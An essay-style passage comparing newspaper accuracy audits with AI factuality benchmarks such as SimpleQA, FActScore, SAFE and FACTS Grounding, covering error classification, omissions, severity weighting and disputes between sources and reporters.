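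In 1979 Douglas Kocher and Eugene Shaw proposed checking newspaper stories without relying on the source's opinion. Their method, record comparison, checks a story against an official record that the researchers have named in advance as authoritative. For a court story, the record might be the court file, which gives the defendant's name, the charge, the date and the sentence.

Researchers who compare a story with official records can list every statement that has a matching record and count how many are right and wrong. This gives an error rate for the checked facts, which a source audit can't. But Porlezza and colleagues point out that most of the information in a news story has no official record. A court file won't contain what the victim's family said outside the court, or show whether the story gave the defence a fair hearing. If a story contains 50 facts and the file covers ten, one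 mismatch gives an error rate of 10 percent for those ten facts and no information about the other 40. Names, dates and court sentences are also unlikely to be typical of the rest of a story. Even an official record can be one participant's account, as a police report is.

Later researchers have extended record comparison to whole bodies of coverage. A study described by MediaWell, a website of the Social Science Research Council, compared American news coverage from 1995 onward with government spending on defence, welfare and health. A score near 1 meant that coverage followed spending closely. The *Houston Chronicle* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* scored well. This is record comparison only in a loose sense, because a paper could follow the rise and fall of the defence budget perfectly while printing wrong dollar figures. But the method let the researchers cover many years of news without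 contacting anyone.

### An outside judge

A third possibility is to pay someone with no stake in the story to investigate it. A 1988 study of the *Charlotte Observer* in North Carolina used independent judges and found the method reliable but expensive. An independent judge can consult the record, telephone the source, ask other witnesses and apply the same standard to every story. But the judge starts out knowing less about the story than any participant, and needs time to learn. Stray suggested that newsrooms assign a reporter who had not worked on a story to check it, and he imagined one person checking a couple of stories a day. At that speed, one person would need 200 working days to check a sample of 400 stories, and more than six years to check the 3,287 that sources checked for Maier.

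The 2009 Irish study, by a Dublin City University team working for Ireland's press council and press ombudsman, used both a survey of sources and fact-checking. According to Porlezza and colleagues, only 3.4 percent of the 134 sources who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. (The true base must have been slightly different, since four people out of 134 is 3.0 percent and five is 3.7.) The Irish researchers suggested that the newspaper industry might welcome this result. But their separate fact-check of 54 items found at least one error in 29 of them (54 percent).

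The two figures don't show that the sources missed most of the errors, because one measures how serious errors seemed and the other whether there were any. A newspaper full of misspelled names could produce both results. The fact-check was also a separate exercise. To find out how many errors sources miss, the researchers would have had to give the same stories to sources and fact-checkers and compare the verdicts story by story. With only 54 items, the 95 percent interval for the share with an error runs from 41 to 66 percent, a range that includes the rate from every American audit since 1936. Porlezza lists the 54 percent, which came from fact-checkers, in a table beside rates that came from sources, so readers could mistake it for another result of the same kind.

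### What AI tests check against

Four well-known AI tests published between 2023 and 2025 use different reference material. SimpleQA compares each answer with a stored one. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, SAFE checks them with Google searches, and FACTS Grounding checks them against a document supplied with the question. A language model can do the marking in all four, but which statements it marks as wrong depends heavily on the reference material it uses.

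| Test | Correct statements it may flag | Wrong statements it may pass |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A right answer that differs from a mistaken key | Extra details that the key doesn't cover |
| FActScore | True facts missing from Wikipedia | Mistakes copied from Wikipedia |
| SAFE | True facts that the searches don't find | Mistakes that many websites repeat |
| FACTS Grounding | True facts missing from the document | Mistakes in the document itself |

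SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Each question must have a single answer that won't change over time, and two people had to reach that answer independently before it entered the answer key. An automated judge receives the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, and labels the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. This is an easy task for a language model, because it only compares the reply with the stored answer, for example by recognising that two names refer to the same person. Most of the expense is in writing the questions, and marking each model afterwards costs very little.

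The method is close to Kocher and Shaw's, except that they started with published stories and looked for records, while SimpleQA's writers started with facts that had a clear answer and wrote questions about them. An answer key therefore covers every question in the test but hardly any of what people ask chatbots. The test also becomes less challenging as systems improve. By early 2025, systems with web search were answering about 90 percent of SimpleQA correctly. Without search, scores still differed between models. Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, in September 2025, and two months later Google reported a score of 72 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A score without search mostly measures what a model has memorised, so it is of little use to someone whose chatbot looks things up.

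FActScore, introduced by Min, Krishna, Lyu and colleagues in 2023, deals with longer answers and was tested on short biographies. It splits each biography into "atomic facts", statements that each contain one piece of information. "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw" becomes two, one about her profession and one about her birthplace. A person or a model then decides whether Wikipedia supports each fact. A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. Suppose one biography has 9 supported facts out of 10 and another has 20 out of 40. The FActScore is the average of 90 and 50 percent, or 70 percent, although Wikipedia supports only 29 of the 50 facts, or 58 percent. Human checkers gave the early-2023 version of ChatGPT a FActScore of 58 percent.

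Paying people to check the facts cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. In both versions, "not supported" means only that Wikipedia doesn't back up the statement. This makes little difference for a head of state, because the article is long. A local politician's article may be four sentences long, so a model that correctly names the politician's school could lose a point for it.

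A metric's name doesn't always show what the checker counted. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) used a model from Mistral to score 103 AI-written patient summaries on measures including "FactScore", completeness and faithfulness. The summaries lost marks for faithfulness mostly for ignoring certain instructions, not for getting facts wrong. A reader who took the faithfulness score as a measure of factual accuracy would have mistaken those lapses for factual errors.

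### Searching the web

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published in 2024 by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford, checks claims against the web instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs several Google searches, basing each new query on the earlier results, and then labels the claim supported or not supported.

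SAFE is the nearest automated equivalent of the independent judge in Charlotte, and it is far cheaper. The researchers put the cost at 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for human checkers, so marking 400 answers would cost $76 instead of $1,600. SAFE's labels matched the human labels from FActScore on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. Some disagreement was inevitable even without mistakes, because the people had checked against Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web.

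SAFE's labels can feed into a score that rewards length as well as accuracy, so the score is not an error rate. The researchers choose K, the number of supported facts a reader would want. Precision is the share of claims with support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K set at 64, an answer with 20 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, and scores 0.48. An answer with 80 claims, eight of them unsupported, scores 0.95. That ranking may be right for someone who wants a thorough overview, but it is wrong for someone who will be blamed for any mistake.

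Researchers have since built more thorough automated judges. The judge in *HalluHard* opens the full text of documents it finds, including PDFs, to check whether a cited work supports the claim. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.2 on representative ChatGPT prompts also used an AI model with web access. These judges are popular because they can handle almost any subject, but they share a weakness with anyone who checks a fact by counting how many publications repeat it. The German researcher Barbara Baerns, whose work Porlezza and colleagues summarise, found that around 90 percent of agency news was correct, but that newspapers reprinted the rest uncorrected, which multiplied the errors. An automated judge searching those newspapers would have found plenty of apparent support for a false claim.

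Comparing a model with itself has the same drawback. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, puts the same question to a model several times and flags statements that change between answers as suspect. It needs no reference material, but it misses mistakes the model makes every time, just as an audit comparing Tucson's two newspapers with each other would have missed the errors they shared.

### Supplied documents

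FACTS Grounding avoids the problem of finding evidence by providing it. Google DeepMind released the first version in December 2024 with 1,719 tasks, and keeps about half of them private so that developers can't train models on them. Each task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) and a request, such as to summarise the document or answer a question from it. Automated judges first check whether the reply adequately answers the request. Without this step, a model could get a perfect score by repeating one sentence from the document. The judges then check whether the document supports the reply. FACTS uses three models from different companies as judges and averages their results, because a model may give higher scores to text from its own family.

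In December 2025 Google DeepMind made Grounding one of four tests in a larger FACTS suite. The other three cover questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at launch, 68.8 percent. The separate scores are more informative than the overall one, because a company that wants summaries of its own contracts doesn't need a score that also depends on trivia and photographs.

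Checking a statement against a document is probably the most dependable automated method, because the judge is given all the evidence it needs. But it misses any mistakes in the document itself, much as sending a single-source news story back to its source for checking misses the source's own mistakes.

Human experts can sometimes spot errors in the source document itself. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared AI-written and human-written summaries of medical research. They commented that the AI summaries quoted sources accurately but sometimes repeated incorrect information from poor ones. A judge that only compared summary and source would have accepted those statements, because recognizing the errors requires knowledge of the field.

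The specialists' comments also show the limits of expertise. One couldn't fully assess three of the references because they were unavailable or not in English, and another had to search a medical database for missing files. Several thought they could recognise the AI summaries from clichés or weak references. A checker who has guessed that a text is AI-written may read it more suspiciously or more generously than the others. Newspaper auditors couldn't avoid this problem, since every source knew which paper had printed the story. AI researchers can at least leave the texts unlabelled, though they can't easily disguise a style that checkers might recognise.

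### AI answers that do have a first-hand source

Newspaper audits can check a story with someone who was there, because almost any local news story names a person who was at the meeting or the fire. Most chatbot answers seem to have no such source. A chatbot's explanation of how mortgages work, for example, draws on a huge number of texts, and no participant could say whether it is right. For these answers, researchers have to fall back on records, searches or experts.

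Some AI answers can be checked by a person with first-hand knowledge. A researcher knows what their own study did, much as a witness knows what happened at a fire. Anderson, Kanneganti and colleagues (2023) used this kind of check in *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation*. They gave ChatGPT the full text of five papers by environmental health researchers at or connected with the University of Louisville. For each paper, they asked for a 500-word summary, a summary at an eighth-grade reading level, the most important finding and the real-world impact. One author of each paper then rated all four texts for accuracy, completeness and readability. The instructions didn't mention AI and told the raters only that someone had written summaries of their work.

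The average rating was 3.9 out of 5. The 500-word summaries scored lowest, at 3.4, and statements of the most important finding scored highest, at 4.1. One summary described survey questions about pollution and greenery around people's homes that were not in the study. Another linked wellbeing to cardiovascular disease, when the study had measured the risk of the disease. Both are the kind of error that sources point out in newspaper accuracy audits.

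The ratings cover only five papers, all by the researchers' colleagues, so we can't use them to estimate how often ChatGPT was wrong even in 2023, let alone how often newer models are. Anderson and colleagues also had only one rater for each paper, so they couldn't measure whether co-authors would have agreed. They concluded that authors are well suited to judging accuracy but may not be the best judges of other qualities. For example, an author is poorly placed to judge whether a newcomer will find the summary readable, although two of them did complain that the language was too technical.

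Authors can be impressed for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Philip Moons of the University of Leuven first tried Google's NotebookLM on one of his own articles, turning it into a podcast. He was "flabbergasted by the high quality and how natural it sounded", he recalls in a release from the European Society of Cardiology, but said somebody still had to evaluate its quality and accuracy. He designed a study to do so, and he and his colleagues made ten podcasts, each from one article in a cardiovascular nursing journal. The articles included five original studies, two reviews and a patient's perspective, according to *AI Generated Podcasts for Science Communication* in Optics & Photonics News. This variety is useful because authors have different first-hand knowledge of each type of article. Researchers know what they did in an original study, while review authors know what they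 wrote about other people's studies, which is closer to a reporter's knowledge than to a witness's.

Organisations could play the same role for statements about themselves. A university knows when it was founded, how many students it has and who runs it, and could quickly check a few hundred chatbot statements about such facts. But it also has a reason to call an unflattering statement wrong. Tillinghast suggested that sources perceive more errors as their vested interest grows, and a press office has a larger interest than most. The San Jose examples suggest accepting an organisation's corrections of its own names, titles and dates fairly readily, but having someone else check its complaints about how a chatbot described a lawsuit. In the international study of news answers, the participating broadcasters used their own journalists as checkers, which raises a similar question about their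 stake in the result.

A paper's author differs somewhat from a news source, however. A witness can tell us that a story is false even if the reporter copied every document correctly, whereas an author checking a summary is mostly comparing one text with another. An automated judge given the paper can also do that, for cents. But the author knows things the paper doesn't state, such as what a vague sentence in the methods section was supposed to mean. Authors' time is expensive and each can check only their own work, so the best approach may be to have them mark a small set of summaries and then see how well an automated judge reproduces their verdicts. The resulting error rate would apply to summaries of research papers, and a chatbot that does well on those could still be wrong about other subjects, such as mortgages.

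## Sorting errors by kind and by seriousness

After a checker marks something as wrong, a researcher has to decide what kind of error it is and how much it matters. Newspaper researchers never settled on one way to do this. Sources in San Jose reported 246 errors, and whether most of them concerned facts or judgement depends on whose rules we apply.

The table below uses Tillinghast's published breakdown to sort those errors by three researchers' rules. The last group combines the nine factual types on the traditional fourteen-item checklist with a catch-all for other factual errors.

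| Error reported | Share of errors | Berry | Tillinghast | Maier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 19% | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective |
| Underemphasis | 9% | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective |
| Overemphasis | 9% | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective |
| Other faults of judgement | 10% | Subjective | Subjective | Subjective |
| Misquote | 10% | Objective | Subjective | Objective |
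| Faulty headline | 6% | Subjective | Subjective | Objective |
| Names, numbers, dates and other facts | 36% | Objective | Objective | Objective |
| Total subjective | | 53% | 63% | 47% |

Tillinghast found the same problem in five earlier audits, where between half and two-thirds of the errors were subjective, depending on how he classified misquotes. Reporters in San Jose rejected nearly all the complaints about subjective errors, so classifying an error as subjective affects how seriously a newsroom takes the complaint.

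Misquotes are hard to classify because the word covers two kinds of complaint about inaccurate paraphrase. Some are about which words the source used, and others are about whether the paper's words mean the same thing. One man said he had told a reporter that gold hunters would find at least $30 worth a day, but the paper printed $30 as the average. The reporter's notes recorded him saying "average" several times. A recording would have settled that dispute. It wouldn't have helped the college newspaper adviser who had talked about beer and wine advertisements and found them described as liquor advertisements, because the reporter thought beer, wine and liquor all belonged "in the same alcoholic bag".

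Headlines, too, can get a fact wrong or combine two correct facts in a way that somebody resents. Tillinghast mentions a Ku Klux Klan member running for office in Southern California who agreed that he was a Klansman and a candidate but objected to a headline that called him a Klan candidate.

A checklist also affects which errors people report. Steve Barkin and Mark Levy studied the correction columns of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and concluded that earlier researchers had defined objective errors too narrowly. Wrong descriptions and wrong explanations, neither of which is on the traditional list, made up more than 32 percent of the objective errors in those columns. In the San Jose results, the catch-all category, "general factual errors", similarly accounted for 21 of the 36 percentage points in the factual group, more than names, numbers, dates and all the other specific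 types combined. In one case, the paper had called someone the owner of a building when they were president of the company leasing it.

Maier's questionnaire had eleven boxes for factual errors but none for a wrong description or explanation. If the correction columns were typical, and sources who couldn't find a suitable box ticked nothing, his audit would have missed about a third of objective errors. The actual share was probably smaller, because some sources would have ticked the nearest box, such as "job title wrong". Correction columns also contain only the errors that a paper has agreed to correct, which may not be typical of all errors.

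Researchers who study science reporting have had similar trouble. Carsten and Illman, in *Perceptions of accuracy in science writing*, report that many complaints from scientists concern completeness or style, and that researchers have no agreed scheme for coding them. Eleanor Singer's *A Question of Accuracy* found that most news reports of published research introduce an error of omission, emphasis or fact. That result combines all three, so we can't tell from it how many reports got a fact wrong.

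### What American and Swiss sources reported

Porlezza and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. For each type of error, they give the share of stories in which sources reported it and its average severity on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The table lists the types in order of how often American sources reported them.

| Error type | Class | US: stories | US: severity | Swiss: stories | Swiss: severity |
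|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | Subjective | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
| Quotes distorted | Subjective | 21.3% | 2.9 | 28.0% | 2.6 |
| Misquoted | Objective | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Story sensationalised | Subjective | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Headline wrong | Objective | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Numbers wrong | Objective | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
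| Numbers misleading | Subjective | 12.7% | 3.1 | 14.3% | 2.7 |
| Story understated | Subjective | 10.6% | 2.9 | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Misspelling | Objective | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Job title wrong | Objective | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | Objective | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |
| Location wrong | Objective | 2.7% | 2.9 | 3.1% | 3.3 |
| Time wrong | Objective | 2.2% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 2.7 |
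| Date wrong | Objective | 2.2% | 3.1 | 3.1% | 3.0 |
| Address wrong | Objective | 1.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| Age wrong | Objective | 1.4% | 2.6 | 2.6% | 2.2 |

Missing information was the most common complaint in both countries. Wrong dates, ages and addresses each appeared in only a few percent of stories, though they are probably what most people imagine when they think of newspaper errors.

Two pairs of rows suggest that many sources didn't separate objective from subjective errors as the researchers intended. American sources ticked "misquoted" in 21.0 percent of stories and "quotes distorted" in 21.3 percent. They ticked "numbers wrong" in 12.9 percent and "numbers misleading" in 12.7 percent. The Swiss figures are nearly as close. The table doesn't show how many sources ticked both boxes of a pair, so the similar percentages could be a coincidence.

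If Maier had moved misquotes and headlines out of the objective class, as Tillinghast did, the share of American stories with an objective error would have dropped from 48 percent to somewhere between 13 and 45 percent. The lower limit comes from wrong numbers, one of the remaining types, which sources reported in 12.9 percent of stories. The upper limit is the sum of the percentages for all nine remaining types, which assumes that no story had more than one of them. These limits are rough, because the American column adds up to about 1.7 errors per story but Maier reported an average of 1.36, so he can't have calculated the two figures in quite the same way.

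The classification of headlines also affects the comparison between countries. The Swiss rates of objective error and of wrong headlines were each 12 points higher than the American rates. Swiss papers also had more misquotes and wrong names, so headlines may not explain the whole gap in objective error. But the gap could have been a good deal smaller under Berry's rules, which treat headlines as subjective.

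### True statements that mislead

One San Jose source complained that a story on whether the Yellow Cab Company could go on operating didn't say until its sixth paragraph that the company had broken a city ordinance by switching to an owner-operated system. The source accepted the fact but objected to how far down the reporter had put it. In another study that Tillinghast describes, a new school official objected because the reporter had mentioned the official's race high in the story, which made it seem more important than the official's qualifications.

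A claim-by-claim AI test can't detect either problem. It also can't detect an omission, because it scores only the claims an answer makes. Suppose an answer about a drug makes ten correct claims, one of which is a warning that pregnant women shouldn't take it. The answer scores 100 percent with or without the warning. Splitting the answer into claims also removes their order and whatever a reader would infer from seeing them together.

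*SoK* (2026), a survey of logical methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods. A claim can follow correctly from its premises and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. Splitting a text may preserve the truth of each part but lose what the whole implied. The survey found no established test of whether splitting preserves even the truth, and it describes mixed evidence on whether splitting makes checking more accurate. The problem is smaller for arithmetic. VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against companies' filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

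Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly claim-by-claim checking handles a misleading order of events. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and literary texts. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, listed the events in each summary. The researchers shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary that presented the events as if they had happened in the shuffled order. In one example, a man is violent towards his partner, who leaves him and later goes out with someone else. In the shuffled version, the outing comes first and seems to have provoked the violence.

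The researchers controlled how far they shuffled the events by counting the pairs of events that ended up in the wrong order. At the easiest level, they reversed 80 to 90 percent of the pairs. At the hardest, they reversed only 5 to 15 percent, which is three to six of the 45 pairs in a summary with ten events.

They then measured how often each checking method scored an accurate summary above a misleading one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, did so 50.45 percent of the time. Methods that checked whole sentences did slightly better, at 52 to 57 percent. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary alongside the original, reached 64 percent, the best result. FActScore used the same model to check its claims, so the difference came from how the researchers used the model. Newer models would probably do better when given the whole text, but not necessarily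 when given one true claim at a time, because nothing in the claim is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also built DoveScore, a method that checks the chronological order of events as well as the individual facts. It beat the existing claim-splitting methods by more than 8 percent. But the Yellow Cab story had no events in the wrong order. Journalists put the most important facts first, so readers can judge a fact's importance from its position in the story, and a timeline doesn't show that.

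### Measuring what an answer leaves out

To count omissions, a checker needs a list of what the answer should have contained. Newspaper sources each have their own idea of what a story should include, which makes omissions easy to report but hard to count consistently. In one San Jose complaint, the sponsor of an event commemorating the Emancipation Proclamation wanted the story to explain why the commemoration was important and what effect the organisers hoped it would have on young people, but a reporter could reasonably have left that out.

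Experts checking AI answers notice omissions too. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) studied answers to questions about research papers, and all ten experts who evaluated answers without being told what to look for pointed out some form of incompleteness. The scheme codes an answer as incomplete, incorrect or both, which keeps omissions separate from other errors. Its types of omission include missing the main point, ignoring a section or a whole paper, giving an incomplete definition and leaving gaps in a timeline. In one answer, the model omitted an exponentially growing computation, the main limitation behind all the others.

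Automated methods have to build the list of relevant facts. Dejl, Barry, Pascale and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, point out that early methods mostly measured precision and neglected recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. They tried asking a language model directly which facts were missing. They also tried generating questions from background documents, answering them once from the documents and once from the model's answer, and comparing the results. Some of the background documents contradict one another, and each test answer reflects only some of them, so the researchers know which side it leaves out. This makes the test one of the few in AI that resemble a news source's complaint about a one-sided story.

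In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) also consider how important a missing fact is. Their system searches for documents relevant to a question and extracts a list of separate facts from them. An AI judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The system converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and adds the two to get the fact's weight, so a fact rated 5 for both has a weight of 2 and a fact rated 2 for both has a weight of 0.5. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the listed facts.

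Suppose the list has one fact with a weight of 2 and four with a weight of 0.5. An answer that includes only the most important fact has an ordinary recall of 20 percent, and one that includes only the four minor facts has 80 percent, but both have a weighted recall of 50 percent. Weighting improves on the SAFE score, which counts any supported claim towards recall, however trivial. But the judge's ratings, like a source's, are still opinions about what matters, and the list can be no better than the documents the search finds.

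Jafari and colleagues tested six models, all small or old by 2026 standards, and found that the models covered a few central facts more reliably than the full list. They also write in their summary that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That was true for biographies and for a mixed set of writing tasks, but on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, three of the six had higher recall than precision. Precision was low, between 29 and 39 percent on LongFact, partly because the researchers counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved documents supported it. The documents contradicted far fewer claims than they failed to support, so these figures don't mean most of what the models wrote was false.

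Omissions are easiest to define when the task specifies what the answer must contain. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tests how well models extract information from medical records. Its marking scheme counts an omission when an answer leaves out a required detail, such as a dose, a date or which side of the body is affected. It also counts overgeneralisation as omission, so if the record says that a patient received 1 gram of the antibiotic ceftriaxone every 24 hours, "antibiotic given" is an omission even though it is true. But the score is either 0 or 1, so an answer that misses one required detail gets the same mark as one that misses ten.

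Newspaper sources also complained about lost details, but the effect was often different. The San Jose paper dropped the fire captain's restriction to illegal fireworks, which made the statement about bottle rockets broader and probably false, so a claim checker with the right records could catch it. "Antibiotic given" would pass because it is still correct, though vaguer than the original. A test for overgeneralisation therefore has to compare an answer with the detail in its source as well as check whether each statement is true.

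An ordinary question to a chatbot may come with no source document or list of required details. *LongRecall* (2025), which introduces another method for measuring completeness, says that judging completeness in fully open-ended settings remains unsolved. Someone who asks how mortgages work could want three sentences or thirty pages. Researchers have to decide how much detail an answer needs before they can say what it left out.

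### How serious the errors were

On average, sources rated objective and subjective errors as equally severe within each country, at 2.8 out of 7 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland. Most of the errors therefore seemed fairly minor to them, though these averages could include a few very serious ones.

Porlezza and colleagues observe that the most common factual errors were among the least serious. That fits the Swiss results, in which sources rated wrong headlines 2.4 and misquotes 2.5, but rated wrong names, which were much rarer, 3.6. It fits the American results less well, because sources there rated wrong headlines 3.1, as serious as wrong names, and sensationalised stories 3.2. Only wrong addresses had a higher rating, at 3.3, and they appeared in so few stories (about 56) that the difference may be due to chance. Across all sixteen types, the correlation between frequency and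 average severity is 0.14 in the American data and −0.19 in the Swiss data, so how common a type of error was is a very poor guide to how serious sources thought it was.

Sources in both countries rated misspellings as the mildest errors, but they may not be the best judges. The American Society of Newspaper Editors surveyed readers in the late 1990s and concluded that even small mistakes in spelling and grammar erode public confidence in a newspaper. *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (2017) later found that the effect on credibility was "not so straightforward". A person whose name the paper misspelled, a reader who notices a missing apostrophe and an editor worried about the paper's reputation may rate the same mistake differently.

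The average severity rating is also a flawed measure of quality, because a newspaper can improve it by making more trivial errors. How Swiss and American papers compare depends on the measure. Adding up the frequencies in the table gives Swiss papers 26 percent more errors per story. If we multiply each frequency by its severity before adding, the difference falls to 12 percent, with 5.6 severity points per story for Swiss papers and 5.0 for American ones. By average severity, the Swiss papers do better. All three comparisons use the same questionnaires and assume that Swiss and American sources mean the same thing by a 3.

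### Errors and trust

Maier and the Swiss team also asked sources how credible they found the story and the newspaper. They correlated those ratings with the errors the sources had reported. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that sources tended to give lower credibility ratings when they reported more errors or more serious ones.

| Measure of error | US: story credibility | Swiss: story credibility | US: newspaper credibility | Swiss: newspaper credibility |
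|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objective errors | −0.449 | −0.230 | −0.236 | −0.167 |
| Number of all errors | −0.581 | −0.310 | −0.326 | −0.237 |
| Severity of objective errors | −0.463 | −0.393 | −0.305 | −0.349 |
| Severity of subjective errors | −0.615 | −0.493 | −0.412 | −0.478 |

In the American results, story credibility correlated most strongly with the severity of subjective errors (−0.615). Its correlation with the number of objective errors was −0.449. Squaring the correlations, severity of subjective errors accounts for about 38 percent of the variation in credibility ratings, and number of objective errors for about 20 percent. An audit that counted only wrong names, dates and numbers would miss the complaints most closely connected with distrust.

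We can't conclude from those two figures that severity matters more than number, because one covers subjective errors and the other objective ones. Among objective errors in the United States, severity (−0.463) did only slightly better than a simple count (−0.449). The kind of error seems to have made more difference there than its severity rating. In Switzerland, severity clearly did better than the count, perhaps because Swiss sources reported many small mistakes that didn't bother them much.

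All these correlations may be too strong, because the same people rated both the errors and the credibility. A source who is angry about a story may report more errors, rate them as more severe and call the story untrustworthy. If the source's mood accounted for 30 percent of the variation in both severity and credibility ratings, and nothing else connected them, the two would still have a correlation of −0.3. The influence could also run the other way, with people who already distrust a newspaper finding more to object to.

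The questions about errors and credibility also overlap. The researchers measured a newspaper's credibility by asking whether it was fair, accurate, unbiased, trustworthy, factual and not sensational, so a source who has just ticked "story sensationalised" is answering nearly the same question again. The overlap goes back to how researchers define credibility. In *Measuring the Concept of Credibility*, Gaziano and McGrath (1986) analysed a national American survey and found that twelve qualities tended to go together, including being accurate, being factual, telling the whole story and separating fact from opinion. Sensationalism wasn't one of the twelve, and for newspapers it was grouped with whether the paper was moral and cared what its readers thought.

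Sources were surprisingly forgiving of these problems. On average, they rated the credibility of American papers 5.1 out of 7 and Swiss papers 5.5, and only 3 percent of American sources and 1 percent of Swiss sources said they would be reluctant to help the paper again. An AI study could get cleaner evidence on how errors relate to trust by having experts mark the errors in a set of answers and asking other people, who haven't seen the marks, how much they trust each answer.

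### Weights that change the ranking

Suppose two models answer the same 100 medical questions. Model A makes 38 minor errors, such as a misspelled drug name, and 2 serious ones, such as a dangerous dose. Model B makes 12 minor errors and 8 serious ones. The table shows each model's total when a minor error counts as one point and a serious error counts as one, two or ten.

| Model | Minor errors | Serious errors | Serious error = 1 | Serious error = 2 | Serious error = 10 |
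|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 2 | 40 | 42 | 58 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 92 |

A lower score is better, so B wins if a serious error counts as one or two, and A wins if it counts as ten. The ranking changes when w, the weight of a serious error, is about 4.3, the point where 38 + 2w equals 12 + 8w. We can't tell from the answers whether w should be above or below that number, because it depends on how much harm a dangerous dose would do compared with a misspelling, and on who would be using the model.

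The newspaper ratings can't be used to set the weight either. The most serious type of error in the American table, a wrong address, had an average rating only 1.7 times that of a misspelling. With weights that similar, B would still win comfortably. For the same reason, weighting the American complaints by average severity hardly changes the mix of errors. Missing information makes up 16 percent of all errors before weighting and 17 percent after. Sources also rated errors on a scale from minor to major without being told that a 6 should mean twice as much harm as a 3.

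Weighting serious errors heavily makes the result depend on a few answers. If a serious error counts as ten, B's 8 serious errors contribute 80 of its 92 points. If the sample had happened to contain only 4 of them, B would have scored 52 and beaten A. A researcher who uses heavy weights therefore needs a larger sample than one who counts all errors equally.

AI researchers have begun to weight claims by importance when scoring answers. Jafari and colleagues do this for recall, and they describe a 2025 method by Miriam Wanner and colleagues that does it for precision. Neither method quite rates the seriousness of an error. A small mistake in an important fact may do little harm, and a wrong phone number in the last line of an answer could misdirect someone in an emergency.

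A single score also doesn't show how a model got it. In the LongFact results, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had nearly the same combined score for precision and recall, 30.7 and 30.4. But Gemini had the highest recall of the six models, 44.4 percent, and the lowest precision, 28.6 percent, while Qwen was at about 35 percent on both. Gemini also made the most claims, about eight for every fact on the reference list, compared with five for Qwen. Gemini's longer answers might suit someone who planned to check every claim, but probably not someone who planned to copy them straight into a report.

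If researchers publish the number of errors of each kind at each level of severity, readers can apply their own weights. For models A and B, researchers would need to publish only four numbers. A hospital could give a dangerous dose a weight of 100, and a publisher looking for a proofreading tool could count only the misspellings.

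## Settling disputes over what is an error

Researchers count each error because somebody called it an error, however they weight it. In San Jose, Tillinghast studied how the people accused of making the errors responded.

Sources had claimed 246 errors in 270 stories. Excluding headlines, which reporters don't usually write, sources specified 200 errors in the news copy. The 47 reporters who wrote the stories disputed 78 percent of them. Even when reporters admitted that a story contained mistakes, half the time they said it had fewer than the source claimed. The table shows how often reporters agreed with sources, by type of claim and type of reporter.

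| Group | Claims | Reporter agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective errors | 84 | 46% |
| Subjective errors | 116 | 5% |
| Reporter aged 35 or younger | 109 | 14% |
| Reporter aged 36 or older | 91 | 40% |
| Under 10 years in journalism | 89 | 16% |
| 10 years or more | 111 | 33% |
| Had worked for one or two papers | 59 | 47% |
| Had worked for three or more | 141 | 16% |

If the sources were right every time, the stories had 200 errors, or 0.74 per story. If only the errors that both sides accepted count, there were 44, or 0.16 per story. The higher figure is about four and a half times the lower one. (The rows for age and experience imply 50 to 52 accepted errors, which would make the lower figure 0.19.) Neither figure includes mistakes that the sources missed.

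Tillinghast wrote that even reporters admit to mistakes in two of every ten stories, but that figure is a share of claims, not stories. The 44 errors could have appeared in at most 44 of the 270 stories, or 16 percent, and probably appeared in fewer, because errors cluster.

### Why neither side was simply right

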